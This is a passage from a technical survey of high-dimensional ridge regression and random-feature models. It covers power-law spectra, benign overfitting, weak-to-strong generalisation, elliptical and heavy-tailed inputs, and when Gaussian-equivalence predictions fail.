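- The sum of β_j²/σ_j over the eigenvectors of Σ is finite, where β_j is the coefficient along the jth eigenvector and σ_j its eigenvalue. Cheng and Montanari consider this condition an artefact of the proof.
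- The ratio λ/λ* stays away from 0 and 1, so that neither the implicit nor the explicit penalty dominates completely. Weaker versions of the theorem cover λ = 0.
- The small eigenvalues do not have too much combined variance. For each k ≤ n, divide the sum of all eigenvalues from the kth onwards by the kth. If the eigenvalues decay like a power, it is enough that this ratio stays below about n^1.32 for the variance formula and n^1.16 for the bias formula.

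The last condition replaces any restriction on d. A sample of 1,000 can suffice for infinitely many inputs if their variances fall quickly enough.

### Power-law eigenvalues

Let the kth eigenvalue of Σ be k^(−α) with α > 1, so that Tr Σ is finite although d is infinite. For the minimum-norm interpolator, λ = 0 and the soft count of resolved directions equals n:

n = Σ_k 1/(1 + λ*k^α).

For large n, λ* is small and an integral approximates the sum. Substituting u = k(λ*)^(1/α) gives

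n ≈ (λ*)^(−1/α) ∫₀^∞ du/(1 + u^α).

Hence λ* is proportional to n^(−α). The quantity D in the variance formula has the same form with (1 + u^α)² in the denominator, and integration by parts shows that this integral is 1 − 1/α times the other. So D ≈ n(1 − 1/α), and

variance = σ²D/(n − D) ≈ σ²(α − 1).

This variance stays constant as n grows, even though the data distribution is fixed here, unlike in the proportional limit. Increasing n lowers λ*, so the number of directions the interpolator resolves grows in proportion to n, and it fits noise in the new directions. Cheng and Montanari's theorem for λ = 0 covers this case with a relative error of order n^(−1/15).

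A ridge penalty can stop λ* from falling so fast. Suppose α = 2, σ² = 1, and the response depends only on the first input, with coefficient 1. The bias is then close to (λ*)², and the variance is about 0.79/(n√λ*) because D is close to (π/4)/√λ*. Minimising their sum gives λ* proportional to n^(−2/5) and an error proportional to n^(−4/5).

| Samples | Best λ* | Error with the best penalty | Error of the interpolator |
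|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.005 | about 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0021 | 0.00002 | about 1 |

With 1,000 samples, the tuned regression resolves about eight directions, while the interpolator resolves 1,000. In the tuned regression, the explicit penalty λ accounts for about 99% of λ*.

### When interpolating noise is harmless

An interpolator can reproduce every noisy response exactly and still have an error that goes to zero. Bartlett and colleagues named this benign overfitting. They, and later Tsigler and Bartlett, gave conditions for it in terms of the eigenvalues of Σ, with error bounds that hold up to unspecified constants. Cheng and Montanari derive closely related bounds from the λ* formulas.

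Let k be the number of eigenvalues that are at least λ*, and let

R = (Σ_{j>k} σ_j)² / Σ_{j>k} σ_j².

R is a second kind of effective rank, applied to the tail of the spectrum. If the tail consists of m equal eigenvalues, R = m. As long as D/n stays below 1 by a fixed amount and the eigenvalues do not drop sharply at k, the variance is at most a constant times σ²(k/n + n/R). It therefore vanishes if

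k/n → 0 and R/n → ∞.

The high-variance directions must be few compared with the sample size, and the tail must contain far more directions than samples. The bias also vanishes if the response depends only on directions whose variance is much larger than λ*.

For example, suppose ten directions have variance 1, n² further directions have variance 1/n², and the response depends only on the first ten. For n = 1,000, the tail has a million directions with a total variance of 1, and λ* is about 0.001. The formulas give a variance of 0.011σ² and a bias of about 0.000001r². Least squares on the ten relevant inputs alone, which does not interpolate, would have an excess error of 0.010σ². The interpolator fits the noise using a million tiny coefficients, whose contributions mostly cancel for a new input.

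Both conditions fail when the eigenvalues are k^(−α). For α = 2, about 0.64n eigenvalues are at least λ*, and R is only about 1.9n. A fixed distribution can satisfy the conditions if its eigenvalues decay more slowly, for instance like 1/(k(1 + log k)²). Then k/n falls like 1/log n, R/n grows like log n, and the variance is about σ²/log n. Overfitting is benign here only in a weak sense, because increasing n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only halves the variance, from 0.14σ² to 0.07σ².

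Cheng and Montanari also evaluated the formulas at n = 500 for several rates of eigenvalue decay. The best penalty was positive when the eigenvalues fell quickly, and zero when they fell slowly enough, because in that case the tail of the spectrum already shrank the coefficients.

### Random features with power-law eigenvalues

Defilippis and colleagues extend the dimension-free formulas to random features. Their approximation takes as inputs n, N, the penalty λ, the noise variance and two sequences of numbers that describe the features and the target. To define these sequences, write each feature as a sum of uncorrelated functions of the input. Let v_k be the variance of the kth component, averaged over the random weights, and b_k the coefficient of the corresponding unit-variance function in the target. The soft count is now

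F = Σ_k v_k/(v_k + λ*).

Their equation for λ* then has the same form as at a fixed ratio:

λ/λ* = (1 − F/n)(1 − F/N).

With unlimited data, F equals N, and the remaining error is the sum of b_k²λ*/(v_k + λ*), the part of the target that the N features cannot represent.

For typical spectra and a positive penalty, the true excess error differs from the formula by a relative amount of order 1/√n + 1/√N, up to logarithms. This result assumes that quadratic forms concentrate over both the inputs and the random weights, and Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear features violate this assumption. The formula still matched simulations with nonlinear features of 300 clothing images from the FashionMNIST data set.

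To obtain rates, they set v_k = k^(−α) and b_k² = k^(−1−2αr). A larger r means that the target depends more on the high-variance components and is easier to learn. Suppose N = n^q and λ = n^(−a). Then F grows like n^s, where s is the smallest of a/α, q and 1. The variance is of order σ²n^(s−1). With enough features, the bias is of order n^(−2αsm), where m is the smaller of r and 1. A small s gives a large bias, and s = 1 gives a variance that never falls. The best choice is s = 1/(2αm + 1), with an error of order

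n^(−2αm/(2αm+1)).

No method has a better worst-case rate when r ≤ 1. For r > 1, ridge regression cannot exploit the additional smoothness.

A finite N adds a further bias of order N⁻¹n^(s(1 − α min(2r, 1))). Keeping it below the best error requires

q ≥ 1 − α min(2r, 1)/(2αm + 1).

An older result by Rudi and Rosasco (2017) shows that a number of features of order n^((α−1+2r)/(2αr+1)) is enough for the same rate. This was an upper bound, and Defilippis and colleagues show that it exceeds the number needed when r lies between 1/2 and 1. For α = 2:

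| r | Best error | Features needed | Rudi–Rosasco bound | Both at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | n^(−2/3) | n^(1/3) | n^(2/3) | 100 and 10,000 |
| 0.75 | n^(−3/4) | n^(1/2) | n^(5/8) | 1,000 and 5,600 |
| 1 | n^(−4/5) | n^(3/5) | n^(3/5) | 4,000 and 4,000 |

An easier target needs more features here because the error to be matched is smaller. In the fixed-ratio ReLU example, N had to be about 53 times n to bring the error within 10% of the kernel limit. Far fewer features suffice in the table because the tuned regression resolves only about n^s directions, and because the error can be larger by a constant factor and still achieve the best rate.

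The penalty λ matters as much as the number of features N. For r = 0.5 and N = √n, the best penalty gives an error of order n^(−2/3). With a negligible penalty, the regression resolves about √n directions, and the error falls only like n^(−1/2). For r < 1/2, the number of features can regularise in place of the penalty, so with N at the minimum required, any λ smaller than the best one gives the same rate.

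### A student that learns faster than its teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a student model trained only on a weaker teacher's labels predicts better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues observed this in 2023 when they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* examines whether the student's error can also fall at a faster rate than the teacher's. Both models are random-feature regressions. The teacher trains on n noisy responses, and the student trains on new inputs with the teacher's predictions as labels.

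The student's error can fall faster than the teacher's if the teacher resolves too many directions. Suppose α = 2 and r = 0.5, and the teacher has at least n features and almost no penalty. The teacher then resolves a number of directions proportional to n, and its error stays at a constant multiple of σ². The student is trained on n inputs labelled by the teacher, with at least n^(1/3) features and a penalty at which it resolves about n^(1/3) directions. Because the teacher's noise is spread over about n directions, the student reproduces a share of order n^(1/3)/n of it. The student's error is therefore of order n^(−2/3), the best possible rate for this problem.

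The student's rate is no better than that of a well-tuned teacher, because training the teacher with the right penalty would have removed the same noise. The teacher in this example has enough features but is weak because its penalty is poorly chosen. A student can also achieve a better rate than a teacher with too few features, even when the original responses contain no noise, but only if r > 1/2 and the student has more features than the teacher.

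The paper's approximation theorem for the student has an additive error term, so it proves faster rates only where the student's error falls slowly, with α close to 1 and r close to 0. This range includes cases where the teacher's error stays constant and the student attains the best rate. Elsewhere, the rates are those of the approximating formula, which agreed well with simulations of a linear model in 20,000 dimensions.

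### When two limits disagree

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a simpler pair of models. Teacher and student are both minimum-norm interpolators on the same d features, with no penalty. The teacher trains on n noisy responses, with d/n fixed above 1, and the student trains on m new inputs labelled by the teacher. The eigenvalues are k^(−α), with α between 1 and 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, and the coefficients are random with no preferred direction.

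The student's coefficient vector is the projection of the teacher's onto the span of the m inputs. If m ≥ d, the student matches the teacher exactly, so it can improve on the teacher only when there are fewer labels than dimensions.

Suppose first that m stays fixed while n and d go to infinity. The teacher's error approaches its variance V. Most of this error lies in directions that m samples cannot resolve, so to the student it looks like label noise of variance V. By the power-law result above, an interpolator turns such noise into an excess error of about (α − 1)V once m is large. The student also loses some signal, which costs an amount proportional to m^(−(α−1)). For large m, its improvement over the teacher is therefore close to

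V − (α − 1)V = (2 − α)V,

which is the limit that Zeinalpour and Najafi obtain. If α < 2, a large enough fixed m helps. For α = 1.5 and V = 0.1, their low-noise formula puts the threshold at about 5,700 labels, whatever the dimension. If α is between 2 and 2.41 and the noise is below an explicit level, no fixed m helps.

If m grows in proportion to d, the result for α > 2 changes, and the student beats the teacher whenever m/d lies between a critical fraction and 1. With that many labels, the student resolves many of the directions that contain the teacher's noise, so this noise no longer acts like independent label noise. The projection mainly discards low-variance directions, where the teacher's coefficients contain more noise than signal. For α ≤ 2, the student beats the teacher at every fixed m/d below 1.

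With α = 2.2 and little noise, the fixed-m limit thus suggests that teacher labels never help, while the proportional limit suggests that enough of them do. Both results are correct, because the number of labels required grows with d and eventually exceeds any fixed m. For 500 labels and input dimension 1,000, the relevant comparison is between m/d = 0.5 and the critical fraction. The fixed-m result would be misleading here, even though 500 is a fixed number.

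## Data for which the Gaussian predictions fail

The formulas for squared loss assume that quadratic forms in the inputs concentrate. For other losses, the formulas also assume that predictions on new inputs are approximately normally distributed. Real data can violate either assumption.

### Inputs with a random scale

Let x_i = m_i z_i, where z_i is a standard normal vector and m_i is a random nonnegative number, independent of z_i, with E[m_i²] = 1. The covariance of x_i is still the identity, but its length is close to m_i√d instead of √d. El Karoui (2009) studies such distributions, which belong to the elliptical family, in *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices*, partly because of their use in finance. A year of daily returns on S&P 500 stocks gives a matrix of about 250 × 500, and m_i can represent the market's volatility on day i.

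The random scale changes the leave-one-out argument at the quadratic form. For sample i,

q_i = x_iᵀR_i x_i/n = m_i² z_iᵀR_i z_i/n ≈ m_i² q, where q = Tr R/n.

The q_i no longer share a common value. Substituting them into the exact identity Σ_i q_i/(1 + q_i) = d − λ Tr R gives

E[m²q/(1 + m²q)] = γ − λq.

The solution q therefore depends on the whole distribution of m. The equation reduces to the one behind the Marchenko–Pastur law only if m is constant. El Karoui proves that when m varies, the eigenvalue distribution of Σ̂ still has a non-random limit, but this limit differs from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

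For least squares with d < n, letting λ go to zero gives

E[1/(1 + m²q)] = 1 − γ,

and the excess error is σ²q. Because 1/(1 + t) is a convex function of t, the left-hand side is at least 1/(1 + q), and therefore q ≥ γ/(1 − γ). At a fixed covariance, a random scale can only increase the error of least squares. Solving the equation for σ² = 1 gives:

| d/n | Normal inputs | m² = 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability | Student's t inputs, 4 degrees of freedom |
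|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 17.1 |

Long inputs do not fully compensate for short ones, because each sample contributes m²q/(1 + m²q) to the number of fitted coefficients, which is less than one however large m is.

This contribution is the sample's leverage, x_iᵀRx_i/n, which is computable from the training inputs. For normal inputs, all leverages are close to d/n. In the two-scale example at γ = 0.5, they are close to 0.37 or 0.63. El Karoui recommends plotting histograms of the input lengths, divided by √d, and of the angles between inputs before using random matrix results. A random scale can show up in the lengths but not in the angles, because m_i cancels in the cosine.

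Leave-one-out cross-validation remains accurate for these inputs because it uses each sample's own leverage. Generalised cross-validation replaces the leverages with their average, so for least squares at γ = 0.5 it always estimates a prediction error of 2σ². The true prediction errors, including the noise in a new response, are 2.15σ² and 2.56σ² for the table's last two columns.

*Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) derives an equation of the same form for normal inputs. The pairs bootstrap estimates the variance of a coefficient by refitting the model to n samples drawn with replacement from the data. A sample drawn w times has weight w in the new fit, which acts like a squared scale. For large n, w is approximately Poisson with mean 1. The bootstrap then overstates the variance of a least-squares coefficient by a factor that rises from 1.2 at d/n = 0.3 to about 3 at d/n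 = 0.5. Above d/n ≈ 0.63 the equation has no solution, because about 37% of the samples are never drawn, leaving fewer distinct samples than coefficients.

The jackknife, which estimates the variance from leave-one-out fits, overstates it by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) for normal inputs. Multiplying the estimate by 1 − d/n corrects this, but it helped little in simulations with elliptical inputs.

### Robust regression and heavy-tailed inputs

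For a general loss, the left-out residual behaves like v = ε + mτZ, since its estimation error is proportional to the length of the input. The proximal map P uses m²c in place of c, and the two equations for robust regression become

E[P′(v)] = 1 − γ,

E[(v − P(v))²/m²] = γτ².

El Karoui (2018) characterises the limiting error of ridge-regularised robust regression for elliptical-like inputs and heavy-tailed noise. Mai and Liao (2025) explain that this limit depends on the distribution of m but not on whether the coordinates of z are normal.

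*High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* covers scales m with infinite variance. It uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Suppose that P(m ≥ t) falls like t^(−2a) and the noise has finite variance. The squared error in the coefficients of ridge and Huber regression then falls like d/n if a > 1, as it does for normal inputs. If a < 1, it falls faster, like (d/n)^(1/a). Cauchy-like tails have a = 1/2, so the error falls like (d/n)².

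This exponent follows from the least-squares equation. When q is small, E[m²q/(1 + m²q)] is roughly the probability that m² exceeds 1/q, which is of order q^a. Setting this expectation equal to γ gives q of order γ^(1/a). Occasional very long inputs have a large signal relative to the noise, so they help to estimate the coefficients.

This is consistent with the table, which compares inputs with the same finite covariance. If the inputs have infinite variance, the covariance does not exist, and the expected squared prediction error on a new input can be infinite even when the coefficient error is small.

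### Non-normal projections in classification

Even when lengths and quadratic forms concentrate, Gaussian predictions can fail for classification. Mai and Liao study two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, with inputs

x = (ys₁ + e₁)v₁ + … + (ys_d + e_d)v_d.

The vectors v_k are fixed and linearly independent, and the noise variables e_k are independent and symmetric with variance one. Only a fixed number of factors, the informative ones, have nonzero s_k, and all other factors are pure noise.

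The many uninformative factors each have a small weight in a linear classifier's score xᵀβ̂, so their sum is approximately normal. An informative factor has a weight that does not vanish, and its noise keeps its own distribution. With one informative factor, the score behaves like

ψ(ys + e) + τZ,

where ψ and τ are constants and Z is standard normal. Mai and Liao prove that the limiting training and test errors equal those for a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances if and only if the noise in every informative factor is normal. The distribution of the uninformative factors does not matter, provided that they have bounded fourth moments.

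The classifier that assigns each input to the nearer of two class averages shows how large the difference can be. For equally common normal classes with identity covariance and centres 2√2 apart, its limiting error is Φ(−2/√(2 + γ)), by the formula of Dobriban and Wager. Now replace the noise along the line through the centres with a fair coin flip worth +1 or −1. The class means and covariances stay the same, but the error becomes

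½Φ(−(2 + √2)/√γ) + ½Φ(−(2 − √2)/√γ).

| d/n | Error, normal noise | Error, coin-flip noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 17.4% |

Along this line, inputs from one class lie at 0.41 or 2.41 and those from the other at −0.41 or −2.41, so the classes do not overlap. With 20 samples per input variable, the classifier separates them almost perfectly, and the Gaussian formula overstates its error by a factor of nearly 40. With fewer samples, estimation noise spreads the scores into the gap between the classes.

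This classifier is the limit of squared loss with a very large ridge penalty. For squared loss at any penalty, Mai and Liao show that training on the actual data gives asymptotically the same classifier as training on the equivalent Gaussian mixture, so any difference in error comes from the test inputs. Squared loss therefore cannot adapt to a gap between the classes, whereas other losses can, because non-normal noise in an informative factor changes the weight that factor receives under them.

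In a simulation with 800 samples, 200 inputs and coin-flip noise in one of two informative factors, logistic loss was more accurate than squared loss with its best penalty. It was not more accurate when the noise was normal, which agrees with earlier proofs that squared loss is optimal for high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures.

### Targets that depend on one direction

Non-normal predictions can also arise from standard normal inputs when n and N are of order d², which is enough to learn quadratic functions. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* demonstrates this with regression on all polynomials of degree two. The predictor has the form

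f(x) = (xᵀBx − Tr B)/√2,

where B is a symmetric matrix. If B has eigenvalues b₁, …, b_d, rotating the coordinates turns f(x) into

(b₁(g₁² − 1) + … + b_d(g_d² − 1))/√2,

where the g_j are independent standard normals. When many eigenvalues of similar size contribute, this sum is close to normal. When a single eigenvalue dominates, it is close to a shifted and scaled chi-squared variable.

Suppose that the target also has this form, with a matrix B* of Frobenius norm one, and that the responses have no noise. Ridge regression gives a matrix αB* + E, where E is orthogonal to B*. The Frobenius norm of E, here called τ, generally does not vanish, but its operator norm does. The error matrix therefore contributes a normal term τZ to the prediction, with Z standard normal. The contribution of αB* depends on the target:

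- If B* has many small eigenvalues, as a random matrix does, the target behaves like a standard normal variable G and the prediction like αG + τZ.
- If B* = uuᵀ for a unit vector u, the target depends only on G = uᵀx. It equals (G² − 1)/√2, and the prediction behaves like α(G² − 1)/√2 + τZ.

Both cases have the same means and covariances, and the same squared test error, (1 − α)² + τ². But their error rates for predicting the target's sign differ. When α = τ = 0.5, the squared error is 0.5 for both targets, but the predicted sign is wrong 25% of the time for the random target and 29% of the time for uuᵀ.

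When n and N are only proportional to d, random features can fit only a vanishing fraction of any quadratic function. The chi-squared term then disappears from the prediction, so Gaussian equivalence can hold in the proportional regime even for targets that depend on one direction.

The paper tests the equivalence in simulations with d = 50, n = 1,250 and ReLU features. One target is a polynomial with random coefficients, and the other is a single-index target, a function of uᵀx alone. The Gaussian model makes identical predictions for both. The simulations train with squared loss or hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), which support vector machines use, and test with squared error or the misclassification rate. The Gaussian predictions are correct in all four combinations for the random polynomial, but only with squared loss in training and squared error in testing for the single-index target.

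### Conditioning on the target direction

The proposed repair keeps G = uᵀx as it is and replaces only the rest of each feature with a normal variable. With μ2 = E[h(G)(G² − 1)]/√2, feature j becomes

μ0 + μ1(w_jᵀu)G + μ2(w_jᵀu)²(G² − 1)/√2 + normal remainder.

The remainders are independent of G and have the appropriate covariance across features. The only new non-normal variable is G² − 1, so Gaussian min-max comparison still gives exact limits after conditioning on G. If the target depends on k directions, the model has k(k + 1)/2 such quadratic terms.

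The paper proves that this conditional model gives the correct limiting training error and, under further conditions, the correct test error. The theorems assume a smooth convex loss and a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient μ1 shrinks slowly as d grows. They therefore do not cover the ReLU, although the conditional predictions match the ReLU simulations.

The conditional model also improves predictions of how many features a classifier needs to fit all its training labels. In simulations with d = 50 and labels from a logistic model with a single-index function, its predictions were close, whereas the ordinary Gaussian model predicted the wrong threshold. If the labels are completely random, about n/2 features are enough, as in Cover's result for linear classifiers.

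### Why squared loss is more forgiving

The second leave-one-out equation contains E[(v − P(v))²], where v is a left-out residual. For squared loss, P(v) = v/(1 + c), so this expectation equals c²/(1 + c)² times E[v²], and a Gaussian model with the right means and covariances reproduces E[v²]. For hinge, logistic or Huber loss, P is nonlinear, so the expectation depends on the whole distribution of v. Similarly, the squared test error depends only on second moments, but the misclassification rate depends on the shape of the score's distribution.

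When squared loss is used for both training and testing, the Gaussian predictions therefore hold even if the projections are non-normal, but they can still fail if the inputs have random scales, because these change c from one sample to the next. The least-squares errors in the first table differ even though the inputs in all three columns have the same covariance.

Squared loss also does not protect against dependence between samples. In magnetic resonance imaging, for example, the rows of X are a random selection of distinct rows from a Fourier matrix, so they are exactly orthogonal. Take n < d such rows, scaled to have squared length d. Then XXᵀ = dI, and the variance of the minimum-norm interpolator is

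σ²Tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹] = σ²/γ,

compared with σ²/(γ − 1) for independent normal inputs. At γ = 1.1, these are 0.91σ² and 10σ². The orthogonal design has no peak at the interpolation threshold because none of the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ is small.

A different random model works for such designs. According to Maleki and colleagues, many estimators have errors very close to those they would have if the design matrix kept its singular values but had uniformly random singular vectors. Existing proofs require a strongly convex objective, which excludes the lasso, the sparse regression method that penalises the absolute values of the coefficients.

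### Real data and trained features

Gaussian predictions have also succeeded in many cases. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* describes Gaussian models as remarkably accurate in extensive numerical studies of real data and of features from trained neural networks, including studies by Bruno Loureiro and colleagues in 2021 and by Alexander Wei, Wei Hu and Jacob Steinhardt in 2022. Mai and Liao note that formulas derived for Gaussian data have repeatedly matched results on image data sets of moderate size. The earlier tests on clothing images and brain-imaging inputs agreed with the theory too.

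The Gaussian predictions can match the results of ridge regression even when the data are not normal. The Gaussian model uses the means and covariances of the actual features, and under squared loss the error often depends only on these. A successful test with ridge regression is therefore weak evidence that the formulas would also predict the misclassification rate of a logistic or hinge-loss classifier on the same data.

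The formulas are also difficult to apply to correlated inputs. Maleki and colleagues point out that inference methods for correlated normal inputs often assume Σ is known, but in practice it has to be estimated. They say that, as of May 2026, researchers are actively studying when Gaussian equivalence holds or fails and whether it can be repaired.

The results on random features also assume that the weights w_j do not depend on the training samples. If gradient descent trains the first layer on the same data, the weights depend on those samples, and removing one sample changes the features. A pretrained network can still satisfy the assumption if one fits only its last layer, using new samples. The formulas then predict how well regression works with these features, but they do not describe how the network learned them.

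For a single-index target, learning the features could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Fixed random features need on the order of d² samples to fit a quadratic function of uᵀx, because they have to fit it as a general quadratic function of x. Once a network has found the direction u, only three coefficients remain to be estimated.
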